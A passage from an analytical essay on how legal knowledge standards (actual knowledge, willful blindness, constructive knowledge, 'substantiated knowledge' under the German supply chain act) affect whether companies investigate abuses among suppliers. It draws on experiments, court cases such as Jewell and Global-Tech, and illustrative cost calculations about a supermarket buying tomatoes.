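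People sometimes avoid information for unselfish reasons. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which a few people declined to learn what generosity would cost them, so that they would not be tempted to change their minds. A supermarket would do something similar if it paid every farm a higher price, on condition that the farm passed the increase on to its pickers, without calculating whether each farm was worth the money. But such behaviour is rare in the experiments and often disappears when the framing or the incentives change slightly.

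### Does ignorance work as an excuse?

Avoiding knowledge is more attractive if other people accept ignorance as an excuse. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) tested this by adding an observer to the game. The observer saw what the decider had done and how much each player received, and could then punish the decider.

When the recipient ended up with an unfair share, observers punished deciders less if they had chosen not to look than if they had looked and made the same choice. When the outcome was fair, observers punished deciders more if they had not looked. Observers thus treated ignorance as a partial excuse for a bad result, but they also objected to the decision not to look, even when it did no harm.

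Outside the laboratory, the second effect may be much weaker than the first. The observers in the experiment saw both fair and unfair outcomes, and they knew who had looked. Newspapers seldom report that a supermarket failed to inspect a farm where the pickers were paid in full. A company that never inspects will therefore escape most of the blame it deserves for not checking well-run farms, and can still plead ignorance when somebody exposes a bad one.

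Unlike the supermarket in the earlier calculation, which always pays for the remedy once it knows, a real company might find the abuse and fail to act. If the public reacts as the observers did, it will judge that company more harshly than one that never looked. A manager who doubts that the company would pay for a remedy therefore has another reason not to commission an inspection.

### From players to companies

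Compliance departments might avoid knowledge more or less than the players in these games do. A player spends a few minutes alone on a choice worth a dollar, and after clicking, only conscience obliges the player to act. A company may be legally required to pay €500,000, which gives it a stronger motive to stay ignorant. But compliance officers are paid to look for problems, a buyer who cancels an inspection may have to explain why to colleagues, and the money at stake is the company's, not the buyer's.

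The experiments are most useful for showing that avoiding knowledge does not require unusual cynicism. Ordinary students do it for a dollar, with no law involved. The experiments provide no evidence about how often companies do it.

Executives do plead ignorance. The leaders of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, argued at trial that they should be cleared because they had not known of any fraud (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013). A plea of ignorance shows what defendants hope a court will accept, but it does not show that they were ignorant or had taken steps to remain so.

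The number of companies caught ignoring known abuse also cannot settle whether companies avoid knowledge. *Willful Ignorance in Legal Contexts* (Dong, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which nobody commits the offence knowingly, because the incentives lead people not to inquire. Under those conditions, an authority might find no company that had knowingly left pickers unpaid, even if many pickers had not received their wages.

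### Engineers who were told not to read

American patent law offers a clearer case of companies choosing not to know. A patent holder can recover damages from a company that copied an invention without knowing about the patent. But a court can award up to three times those damages if the company infringed willfully, which generally requires knowledge of the patent. In 1983 the appeals court that hears patent cases began requiring a company that had notice of somebody else's patent to take due care to find out whether it was infringing, which usually meant paying for a lawyer's opinion.

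*Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (Lemley and Tangri, 2003) describes how companies told their engineers not to read patents, because knowing about a patent could raise the damages for infringing it. Governments publish patents partly so that other inventors can learn from them, but the risk of higher damages discouraged engineers from reading them.

The duty of care worked much like a knowledge trigger, since it began with notice of a patent and imposed costs. The example also refines the economic argument about strict liability. A company that infringes unknowingly still owes ordinary damages, which should give it a reason to search for patents. But the extra penalty for knowing infringement gave it a reason not to search, and for many companies that reason was evidently stronger. A supply chain law could create the same conflict if it made companies pay for all the harm at their suppliers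 but punished them much more severely for harm they had known about.

Later decisions reduced the incentive but did not remove it. In 2007, the appeals court abolished the duty of care in *In re Seagate* and required patent holders to prove that an infringer had been at least reckless by an objective standard. In *Halo v. Pulse* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected that test as too rigid and told courts to judge a company's conduct by what it knew at the time. An engineer's knowledge of a patent can therefore still weaken the company's position.

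Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that organisations adopt ignorance as a policy, but Lemley and Tangri don't report what share of companies follow the practice they describe. Reading patents is also slow, and most are irrelevant to any given product, so some engineers would have left them unread even if nobody had told them to. And an engineer who skips a patent is less likely to feel guilty than a buyer who suspects that pickers are going unpaid.

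### Companies that could not trace their metals

Rules on conflict minerals make it possible to compare many companies at once. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, because armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had used the trade to finance themselves. A company that files reports with the US securities regulator and needs these metals for its products must make a reasonable inquiry into where they came from. If it has reason to believe they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, it must investigate further and publish a report.

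The law thus combines a standing duty to ask with a further duty that depends on the answer. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, studied the first reports, which more than 1,300 companies filed in 2014. Almost 80 percent of the companies admitted they could not determine the country of origin of their metals. Only 1 percent could certify with confidence that their products were free of conflict minerals.

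The 80 percent may reflect the difficulty of tracing ore, so it should not be read as a measure of willful ignorance. Ore passes through traders and smelters, which mix material from many mines, and a manufacturer may be several contracts away from any of them. Kim and Davis found that companies with larger and more dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare their products conflict-free, as one would expect if tracing was difficult. The finding also fits avoidance, though less well, since a company with more suppliers may have more to fix if it finds out.

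The rule's details make avoidance a less convincing explanation. A company that traced its tin to a mine run by an armed group could keep buying it. The main consequence of such a finding was embarrassment, so companies had less to gain from not knowing than they would under a law that requires a remedy. For the first two years, the regulator also let companies describe the origin of their metals as undeterminable. Many probably followed the rule, received incomplete answers from their suppliers and reported that. Others may have sent a questionnaire they expected nobody to answer, and their reports would have looked much the same.

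Some companies did much more. In January 2014, months before the first reports were due, Intel announced that its new microprocessors would be conflict-free, which the law did not require. Intel concentrated on smelters because there are far fewer of them than mines and most of the metal passes through them. The claim was Intel's own, and a well-known company with a large budget could expect its reputation to benefit. Even so, Intel's effort shows that a determined buyer could learn a good deal about firms it had no contract with. The Nordic companies that opposed a focus on direct suppliers were also willing to look further than the law would have required.

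So the fact that most companies could not trace their metals in 2014 did not mean that tracing was impossible. It may have been too expensive for them, or brought them too little benefit. A survey that asks companies how far they can see along their supply chains has the same weakness, because it records what they know but not whether they wanted to know it.

Researchers could run an experiment in which they send companies a free inspection report on one of their indirect suppliers and tell half of the companies, chosen at random, that reading it might create a legal duty to act. If fewer companies in that half opened the report, the possible duty would be the likely cause.

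None of these studies has done this with companies, and none compares companies under a knowledge trigger with similar companies that must map their risks in advance. Comparing direct with indirect suppliers under the German Act would not isolate the trigger's effect, because under any law a supermarket would know less about the farm, an indirect supplier, than about the packing house, a direct one. A fair comparison would need similar companies buying from the same farms under different rules.

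## When does the law treat not knowing as knowing?

A legislature can keep a knowledge trigger and still try to remove the reward for ignorance by telling courts and authorities to treat some ignorant companies as if they knew. The effect depends on whether the law counts only deliberate ignorance or also ignorance that a more careful company would have avoided. Criminal courts developed the narrower rule because many offences require knowledge, and a smuggler can easily choose not to look inside the car.

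### A hidden compartment and a copied fryer

A stranger in a Tijuana bar asked two visitors from Los Angeles whether they wanted to buy marijuana, then offered them $100 to drive a car across the border. One of them, Jewell, accepted. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the boot and the rear seat. Jewell testified that he had not known the marijuana was there. He may have been lying, but there was also evidence that he knew about the compartment and avoided finding out what was in it so that he could deny responsibility if officers stopped him.

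In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered a law that punished only people who imported or possessed drugs "knowingly". The trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. Nine of the thirteen appeal judges approved this instruction. They reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people commonly say they "know" things they are not certain of. They also wrote that if only positive knowledge counted, drug traffickers would take full advantage of the rule, and many couriers could truthfully testify that they had no such knowledge.

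The judges relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a criminal code that the American Law Institute drafted for states to adopt or adapt. Under that section, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not.

Judge Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the jury had not been told about either part of this definition. A child given a gift-wrapped package by his mother in Mexico may decide to carry it home without learning what is inside, he wrote, but is innocent unless aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Kennedy also feared that jurors would convict Jewell merely because a reasonable man would have searched the car. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, meets both concerns by requiring awareness of a high probability and protecting a defendant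 who honestly believed otherwise or was simply "negligent, careless, or foolish".

The Supreme Court extended willful blindness to a civil case in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, text on FindLaw). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents but did not tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying he had found no infringement, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers for the American market.

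SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its American customers to infringe the patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the customers' acts infringe. Eight of the nine justices found enough evidence that Pentalpha had blinded itself to the infringement. They could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to let Pentalpha plausibly deny that it knew.

The Court set two requirements for willful blindness in *Global-Tech*:

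1. The defendant personally thought it highly probable that the fact was true.
2. The defendant deliberately did something to keep from finding out.

It distinguished this from two less serious states of mind, recklessness and negligence. The last column below applies the distinctions to the supermarket that buys its tomatoes through a packing house.

| State of mind | What it requires | The tomato buyer |
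|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Knowing the fact | Reads the union's letter about withheld wages |
| Willful blindness | Believing the fact highly probable and acting to avoid confirming it | Concludes from the price that the farm is probably cheating its pickers, and cancels a visit |
| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk | Knows that many farms in the region withhold wages, and orders anyway |
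| Negligence | Not knowing of such a risk, but having reason to | Never thinks about wages, although a careful buyer would have |

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha showed "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it required neither a high probability nor an active effort to avoid the truth.

The requirement of active effort makes *Global-Tech* narrower than the Model Penal Code. Suppose the buyer concludes from the price that the farm is probably cheating its pickers, but never had a visit planned that it could cancel. Under the Code, the buyer already knows, because awareness of a high probability is enough. Under *Global-Tech*, a court would have to decide whether doing nothing can be a deliberate action. Older authorities suggest that it can. The Ninth Circuit quoted the English scholar Glanville Williams, who thought it enough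 that a person became suspicious and deliberately chose not to enquire further.

### Is the person who avoids knowing as guilty as the person who knows?

Courts traditionally justify the willful blindness doctrine by saying that people who deliberately avoid knowing are as guilty as people who know. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, doubted this. He asked whether a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court is really no worse than one who avoids learning that the client is lying, and wrote that the answer is not obvious.

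Kennedy cited the legal philosopher David Luban, whose article *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) makes blame depend on why a person stays ignorant. Luban contrasts a fox, who arranges ignorance in advance as a defence for wrongdoing, with an ostrich, who cannot face an unpleasant truth. A purchasing director is a fox if they ban farm visits so that the supermarket can keep buying cheaply and deny everything. A junior buyer who dreads what a visit might reveal is an ostrich, and might well have reported the withheld wages after learning of them. Experiments in which people could decline free information suggest that many of those who declined would have behaved better had they known. A buyer who would have reported the wages is a better person than one who knows about them and carries on. But that buyer's ignorance also harms the pickers, whereas a buyer who would have ignored the facts anyway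 does no extra harm by avoiding them.

Some would object to treating willful blindness as knowledge even if the two were equally blameworthy. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender, in a 1994 article on willful ignorance and the "equal culpability" thesis, connected the debate to the principle of legality, which says that courts may punish only what the law forbids. Kennedy had made a similar argument in *Jewell*. If a statute requires knowledge, judges may not substitute another state of mind just because they find it equally blameworthy. This is a strong objection to judges who stretch the word "knowingly", but a legislature can avoid it by writing willful blindness into the statute.

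In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch defends treating some ignorant defendants as if they knew, but argues that the present doctrine is only partly justified and needs reform.

Ordinary people also seem to reject equal blame for willful ignorance and knowledge, at least in the laboratory. In an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber, observers punished an unfair choice less if the person who made it had chosen not to learn its consequences.

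But blame matters less for a company facing a fine than for a courier facing prison. If the law fines a company less for harm it avoided discovering than for harm it knew about, the company can save money by not looking. A legislature might therefore set equal fines even if it thought the ignorant company somewhat less guilty. Kennedy argued that the retributive reasoning behind willful blindness had no place in patent law, whose purpose is to promote progress. The majority replied that it saw no reason why progress required protecting companies that took deliberate steps to remain ignorant of other people's patents.

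### The company that never suspects

Willful blindness requires a suspicion, so it does not reach a company organised so that nobody forms one. Suppose the supermarket's buyers see only the price, quality and delivery date of each box of tomatoes. The packing house does not name its growers, and the people who negotiate prices never learn what lawful wages would cost. Nobody has ever proposed a visit, so there is none to cancel. The pickers may go unpaid for years without anyone at the supermarket believing this highly probable.

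The law would probably not treat even a supermarket that did the calculation in the earlier example, and decided not to look because looking cost more, as knowing about the abuse. The supermarket put the chance of abuse at 20 percent. The courts have never set a figure for "high probability", but 20 percent is hard to describe as high.

The result may change if the supermarket buys from ten such farms. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of withholding wages, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. The supermarket can be nearly sure that somebody in its supply chain is going unpaid without strongly suspecting any particular farm. Whether it is willfully blind then depends on which fact the statute requires it to know. It might be willfully blind under a rule about violations "in the supply chain", but would not be under a rule about violations at a named supplier.

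American patent practice shows how a company can use this gap. The companies that told their engineers not to read patents adopted that policy to avoid knowledge, before any particular patent had come to their attention. An engineer who follows the policy has no belief about a specific patent, so does not meet the first requirement of *Global-Tech*. Pentalpha, by contrast, lost because it had chosen a particular fryer to copy.

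The second requirement, deliberate action, leaves another gap, because it makes the doctrine weakest against those who stay ignorant by doing nothing. In the experiments, people stayed ignorant most often when ignorance was the default, as it is for the supermarket.

### What a careful company would have known

Constructive knowledge closes much of this gap because it does not depend on what the company suspected. American product safety law has combined it with a knowledge trigger since 1978. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect, breaks a safety rule or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury (CPSC, 2019). Without a further rule, a toaster maker could avoid this duty by not reading customer complaints.

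Section 1115.11 of the Commission's regulations, headed "Imputed knowledge", prevents this partly by treating a company as having information once it reaches any official or employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. So the toaster maker cannot protect itself by keeping its managers uninformed while its repair technicians keep seeing burnt cables. Lawyers call this imputation, and it raises a harder problem when an AI agent rather than an employee receives the information.

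The Commission also treats a company as knowing what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including what it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints and by investigating a reported death or serious injury reasonably quickly. The regulations list sources that a company should study, such as lawsuits, quality control data, laboratory tests, consumer complaints and requests to return products. The company must consider information it "reasonably should have obtained" as well as what it has. The rule remained in the regulations in December 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *General Interpretation*.

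Another provision makes reporting less risky. A company that files a report need not admit that its product is defective and may expressly deny it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also urges companies to report if in doubt. A company that denies the defect must still pay for a recall if one proves necessary, but the denial makes an early report less damaging in a later lawsuit.

This approach works better for faulty toasters than for tomatoes picked by unpaid workers. A customer whose toaster catches fire can read the maker's name on the bottom and write to it, so a reasonable maker will have complaints to check. Unpaid pickers may never have heard of the supermarket that sells the tomatoes, and the duty to verify complaints adds little if none arrive. The pickers would have to rely on the broader test of what a reasonable supermarket in the same position would know, and a court might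 disagree with the supermarket about whether that includes the name of the farm.

EU law ties constructive knowledge to a duty to search. As adopted, the due diligence directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), required companies to address harm that they had identified or "should have" identified through the search it prescribed. A company that searched badly could not use the gaps in its results as an excuse. An authority could compare what the company found with what a proper search would have found, without having to establish what anyone suspected.

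But a company can be at fault only for missing what the required search would have revealed. The EU narrowed that search in February 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, companies start with a scoping exercise based "solely on reasonably available information" and then examine in depth the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. If nothing reasonably available points to wage theft in a tomato-growing region, it is hard to argue that the supermarket should have identified it at the farm.

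### Children whose age nobody asks

US lawmakers have argued for years over the same choice of standard in children's privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) generally requires an online service to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. A service aimed at the general public has this duty only if it has actual knowledge that the user is a child, so it can avoid the duty by not learning its users' ages. IAPP's *A view from DC policymakers battle over knowledge standards* reports that Representative Kathy Castor called this a loophole that lets platforms ignore children.

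In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package combining COPPA 2.0, an update of this law, with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) (The Washington Times, 2026). KOSA would require platforms to adopt safeguards for minors. The package did not become law, and the knowledge standard remained one of the points in dispute.

An earlier House version of KOSA covered services that had actual knowledge of a user's age or acted in "willful disregard" of it. Critics thought this standard was too weak, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The earlier House draft of COPPA 2.0 applied a willful disregard standard to large social media platforms and an actual knowledge standard to most other services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026 Redline Comparison of the Children and Teens’ Online Privacy Protection* (2026) shows that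 the new draft replaced both with "knows or should have known" for every service.

The House passed both measures on 29 June 2026 as part of a larger bill, the KIDS Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that "should have known" would probably cover whatever a reasonably diligent person would have learned. Two other parts of the bill, including its rules for data brokers, kept willful disregard, for which a court would probably require the same two elements as in *Global-Tech*. That would make knowledge harder to establish. A platform whose registration form never asks for a birthday, but whose users mostly discuss their homework, might well be liable under "should have known" but not under willful disregard.

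The Senate's version of KOSA uses a third formula, which covers both actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances. A Senate committee approved an amended text on 5 August, but Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent on 30 September. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass it, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Neither chamber's version had become law by then.

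The strongest objection is that companies would protect themselves by collecting more data. Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn’t need to abandon the “actual knowledge” standard* argues that uncertainty about the standard would push them to do this and to choose whichever age checks look safest to regulators, even if users of all ages lose privacy. *The Senate Should Reject KOSA's Privacy Risks* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also warns that KOSA would lead companies to collect more data. KOSA expressly states that it does not require age verification, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators expect platforms to adopt it anyway.

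Unlike the supermarket, a platform can give every user the safeguards meant for minors and never ask anyone's age. This may cost little if the safeguard is a default privacy setting. To do the equivalent, the supermarket would have to pay for a €500,000 remedy at every farm, including the four in five where nothing is wrong.

### Putting a price on culpable ignorance

Suppose lawmakers add a €2 million fine (F) for a supermarket that should have known about the withheld wages but did not. The chances of abuse (p) and exposure (q), the cost of the remedy (r) and the loss of reputation (L) stay the same.

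Not looking: p·q·(r + L + F) = 0.2 × 0.1 × €3,500,000 = €70,000

The €2 million fine raises the expected cost of not looking from €30,000 to €70,000, still less than the €120,000 cost of looking. It adds just €40,000 on average because it applies only if abuse exists and somebody exposes it, which happens in one case in fifty. With the fine, looking becomes the cheaper choice once the chance that somebody exposes existing abuse passes about 17 percent, compared with 40 percent without it.

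These figures assume that the authority can always prove its case after an exposure. Under a willful blindness standard, it would have to prove what the supermarket's buyers believed, so it might rarely succeed. The table compares the standards using invented success rates.

| Rule | Exposed cases that end in a fine | Average cost of not looking | Looking is cheaper once exposure passes |
|---|---|---|---|
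| No fine for ignorance | 0% | €30,000 | 40% |
| Willful blindness | 10% | €34,000 | 35% |
| "Should have known" | 60% | €54,000 | 22% |
| "Should have known", always proved | 100% | €70,000 | 17% |

With these numbers, willful blindness barely affects the supermarket's decision. Constructive knowledge does more, but it still needs help from journalists, unions or inspectors.

A larger fine could make up for a low chance of exposure. If that chance is 10 percent, a fine above €4.5 million would be enough, provided the authority always proved its case, and the German Act allows fines of up to €8 million. But at a farm where nobody investigates and the chance is 2 percent, the fine would have to exceed €28.5 million. Few authorities would impose that on a supermarket over one farm's wages. Pickers with no union nearby, who were already the least likely to be visited, gain the least from the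 new standard.

The fine also gives the supermarket a stronger reason to prevent exposure. With the fine, reducing the chance of exposure by one percentage point saves it €7,000 per farm on average, up from €3,000. The supermarket could reduce that chance by insisting on confidentiality clauses or by making its complaints line hard to find. A "should have known" rule therefore works better if the law also protects the people who bring complaints.

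### Would the standard punish the unlucky?

An authority that judges a company after a scandal already knows what happened, and warning signs look clearer in hindsight. A few late deliveries and an unusually low price may have meant nothing to a sensible buyer at the time. If authorities judge companies by what became obvious only later, they will sometimes fine companies that searched properly.

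Such errors are unfair, and they also weaken the incentive to look. Suppose that inspectors miss withheld wages in three cases out of ten, and that the authority fines the supermarket after any exposure, whether or not it had inspected the farm. The €2 million fine still adds €40,000 to the average cost of not looking, but it now adds €12,000 to the cost of looking. The extra incentive to look therefore shrinks to €28,000, and it would disappear only if inspections never found withheld wages. The remedy is to ask what a reasonable company would have known in the circumstances at the time, as under the American product safety rule, and to accept records of a genuine search as evidence.

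Vagueness is harder to fix. A supermarket cannot know in advance how many tiers of suppliers a reasonable supermarket would investigate, or how often. Regulators can help by publishing examples, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission did with its list of sources and as German officials have done for substantiated knowledge. But a company could use a complete list to work out exactly which information to avoid. Some vagueness is useful because companies have a reason to look if they cannot be sure their ignorance will count as innocent.

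That same uncertainty produces defensive paperwork. The supply chain counterpart of an age check is a questionnaire that the packing house forwards to its farms and the supermarket files to show that it took care. Small suppliers bear much of the cost, and the pickers may gain nothing. A court can discourage this by considering what a document could have revealed. Pentalpha had a lawyer's letter saying that its fryer infringed none of the patents he had found, but the letter counted against the company because the lawyer had not known what to look for. A questionnaire that asks a farm whether it obeys the law deserves little more weight than that letter.

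The "should have known" test is most awkward in an industry where no company checks its suppliers. If courts judge a supermarket by what its competitors do, and none of them knows who grows its tomatoes, each company's failure to check excuses the others, and courts could not find that any of them should have known about the farm. In 2014, almost 80 percent of companies reported that they could not trace their metals, so a manufacturer could have argued that its own inability to do so was normal.

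American courts have long refused to treat common practice as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. The case is a close parallel because the missing precaution was a way to get information. But the ruling was easier to reach because radios were cheap and some tugs had them. A court could use Intel's work with smelters as similar evidence for metals. In an industry without such an example, a court would have to decide for itself what counts as a reasonable search, unless the law has already prescribed one.

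## What did official guidance in Germany change?

The German Act makes the duty towards the farm depend on "actual indications" without explaining the term. The federal government explains it in two answers in the FAQ on its CSR in Deutschland website. These answers make it hard for a company to plead ignorance of a problem that others have already made known, but they have much less effect on problems that nobody has reported.

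### From rumour to indication

Actual indications must have a core of fact that somebody could verify, so opinions and rumours do not count. If a lorry driver tells a supermarket's tomato buyer that growers in the south are all crooks, that is an opinion, whereas a few phone calls could confirm or refute a claim that the farms around a certain town have paid no wages since March.

The fact must also have reached the company's sphere of control, where staff can readily notice it, even if they have not. A message to the complaints line counts. So does a handout from the enforcement agency, BAFA, because the government expects each company's human rights officer to notice what BAFA publishes. Press articles, reports by charities and internet posts count if someone has passed them to the company or if the whole industry knows about them. Information in the databases and case lists that industry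 initiatives keep is more likely to count the more widely it has circulated.

The information must show that a violation is possible, but it does not have to show that one is probable or has occurred at a supplier. The government expressly includes chances below 50 percent.

In the earlier calculation, the supermarket put the chance of withheld wages at 20 percent and decided not to look. Under the guidance, 20 percent would be high enough, so whether the duty starts depends on where the estimate came from. A buyer's hunch contains no fact to verify, but a published report on wages in the region may itself be an actual indication. CSR in Deutschland's possible examples include reports on poor human rights conditions in a production region and the fact that a supplier belongs to a high-risk sector. A suspicion based on facts can therefore start the duty even if the facts concern a region and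 not a particular farm, so the supermarket has less to gain from ignoring the farms it most suspects.

Finally, it must be possible to locate the risk in the company's own supply chain with reasonable effort, using methods that the industry recognises. The more specific the suspicion, the more effort the government expects. The supermarket might respond to a report about wages in one province by asking its packing houses whether they buy there, but if the report names a farm, it might have to check the name against every packing house's list of growers. In effect, the company must do a little research after a first hint, before the full risk analysis begins.

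### The employee who does not exist

Under the government's test, a company has substantiated knowledge if a hypothetical employee who handles due diligence would consider an actual or imminent violation in the supply chain possible. This employee has average experience and understanding and works in a company organised as the Act requires.

The test depends on what a hypothetical average compliance employee would have concluded, although section 9 read on its own seems to depend on what a company's own staff happen to have learned. A buyer who read the report on the province and saw nothing wrong has no excuse if that employee would have been worried. The supermarket cannot use its own disorganization as an excuse either, because the hypothetical employee works for a well-run company. If complaints in Spanish arrive at an office where nobody reads Spanish, the test would probably be applied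 as if somebody there did.

The guidance makes a subjective trigger largely objective and brings it close to the "should have known" standards of other laws. The remaining difference is that the standard is only partly objective about how a company obtains information. The test covers how a hypothetical employee would interpret information that has reached the company or is known throughout the industry, but not what that employee would have found by visiting the farm.

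The government also applies the principles of imputation, including the aggregation of knowledge within a corporate group, and expects companies to process information efficiently. Suppose a Spanish subsidiary of the supermarket receives a union's letter about wages in the province, while only the German head office knows that the packing house buys there. Neither office alone can connect the letter to the packing house, but the group as a whole has the information to do so. The FAQ does not explain how these principles work, so a dispute over such a case would depend on general German law.

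Complaints fit into the same scheme. A group may run a single complaints procedure for all its companies and may combine it with its existing whistleblower channel. Anything that arrives there has reached the company, which must take it into account in its risk analyses. The supermarket may also ask the packing house to identify people who might need the procedure and tell them about it. A supermarket that never asks will receive fewer complaints, and the test of the invented employee does little about complaints that were never sent.

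The guidance changes the supermarket's calculation for farms that somebody has written about. Suppose a report on withheld wages in the province has circulated throughout the industry. The supermarket must now carry out a risk analysis for its farms there, and omitting it is an offence even if every picker was paid in full. Let s be the chance that BAFA checks and imposes the €2 million fine (F) from the earlier example.

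Not looking: p·q·(r + L) + s·F = €30,000 + s × €2,000,000

Looking still costs €120,000, so it is cheaper than not looking once s exceeds 4.5 percent. When the same fine punished only culpable ignorance of abuse that outsiders had exposed, the chance of exposure had to exceed about 17 percent before looking was cheaper. The supermarket can also be fined for a missing analysis in the case of the four farms in five where nothing is wrong. BAFA can discover the omission in the supermarket's files without hearing from anyone at the farm, but the fine encourages looking only if BAFA checks.

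### What 285 allegations contained

*Beyond tier 1* (Blankenbach and Wilks, 2024) offers evidence on how often published information would meet the test. It examines allegations in the database of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, where Blankenbach and Wilks work. They used 2020 and 2021 as a baseline because the Act did not yet apply. The centre recorded 285 allegations against 129 German companies in those two years, mostly from media and NGO reports.

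| Where the alleged harm occurred | Share of allegations | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own operations | 15% | Yearly analysis |
| Direct suppliers | 17% | Yearly analysis |
| Indirect suppliers | 10% | Analysis once the company has substantiated knowledge |
| Suppliers at an unspecified tier | 21% | Depends on the tier |
| After the product or service left the company | 37% | Mostly nothing |

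The knowledge trigger matters for the third and fourth rows, which contain 29 and 61 allegations. Of these 90, 43 percent named the supplier. Another 53 percent gave the country or region and the right at stake, but not the supplier. Three allegations cited only the poor general record of a country or region, and one described risks in aluminium supply chains without giving a place.

One of the named cases closely resembles the tomato example. A study by the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation found labour abuses on five South African orange farms that sold to packing houses supplying German supermarkets. A supermarket that received this study would have had a verifiable fact about a named farm, and could have located the risk by asking its packing houses where they bought their oranges. It would then have had to carry out a risk analysis, even if it doubted the study's findings.

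Blankenbach and Wilks believe that companies could be expected to have substantiated knowledge in all the cases at deeper or unspecified tiers. Most of the allegations seem specific enough, but it is less certain that they had reached the companies. The centre invited the company to respond in 102 of the 285 cases, which would have put the allegation within that company's control. In the others, an authority would have to show that someone else had passed on the report or that the industry knew of it. An entry in a public database does not prove either, but proof may often be easy to find because companies tend to notice articles that accuse them by name.

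The sample also includes only harm that somebody had already connected with a German company, which takes a great deal of research when the harm happens on a distant farm. The 43 percent figure therefore measures how specific published allegations are, not how much abuse goes unpublished. The data also cannot establish where most harm occurs. More allegations explicitly concerned direct suppliers than indirect ones, but the unspecified group is large enough that either could be the larger category. Blankenbach and Wilks nevertheless take the figures as a sign that risks are often more likely beyond tier 1. Their explanation, that abuse deep in the chain often goes unreported, is plausible, but it concerns cases missing from the database.

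### Questionnaires that reveal nothing

Company practice offers some evidence on whether the guidance has removed the incentive. *Lessons learned from Germany with impressions from Norway* (Schönfelder, 2025), an opinion by a lawyer who advises and trains companies on due diligence, describes many companies as concentrating on direct suppliers and trying to avoid obtaining substantiated knowledge. Critics of knowledge triggers predicted this behaviour, and the opinion dates from more than two years after the Act took effect. However, it gives one practitioner's impression, argues against copying the German model in EU law, and does not count the companies involved.

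According to Schönfelder, companies usually sort their direct suppliers by country and sector, then send many of them the same questionnaire. A banana supplier and a T-shirt supplier might both have to state whether they respect the ban on child labour. Many companies also require suppliers to guarantee, under threat of immediate termination, that no human rights violations occur, which gives suppliers a strong reason to hide problems. In the coffee trade, the questionnaire goes to a trader's office in Hamburg, even though the children at risk work on farms.

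This practice wastes small suppliers' time, but it suits a company that would prefer not to know about abuses. Almost every packing house will answer yes when a customer asks whether it respects human rights. The supermarket can file that answer, but it contains no fact about any farm that could count as an actual indication. A question such as "Which farms did you buy from in August, and who recruits their pickers?" could produce such a fact.

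Official advice discourages generic supplier questionnaires. CSR in Deutschland warns companies to expect BAFA to step in if they try to replace their risk analysis with suppliers' assurances. A small supplier with few risks may ask its customer to justify a long questionnaire. Schönfelder reports that BAFA has told companies to work out which risks are relevant to a supplier before asking targeted questions. He mentions the shipping company Hapag-Lloyd as one that uses sector-specific questions.

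According to Blankenbach and Wilks, BAFA also recommends that companies proactively identify and tackle risks beyond tier 1, along the whole supply chain. A supermarket can ignore this recommendation without breaking any rule, and following it will teach the supermarket things that create duties. Schönfelder made the same objection to the European Commission's 2025 proposal, under which the companies that searched most thoroughly would have been the most likely to acquire new obligations. He conceded that a company could use what it learned about distant suppliers to justify spending less on minor risks closer to home, but he expected that many companies' first impulse would be to avoid the knowledge.

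### What the guidance leaves open

The second FAQ answer addresses whether companies must do proactive research to gain substantiated knowledge, but it does not give a yes or no. It requires that indications have reached the company, which suggests that a supermarket need not search for obscure reports, but it also refers to proper organisation and reasonable effort, which suggests that the supermarket cannot simply wait for reports to arrive.

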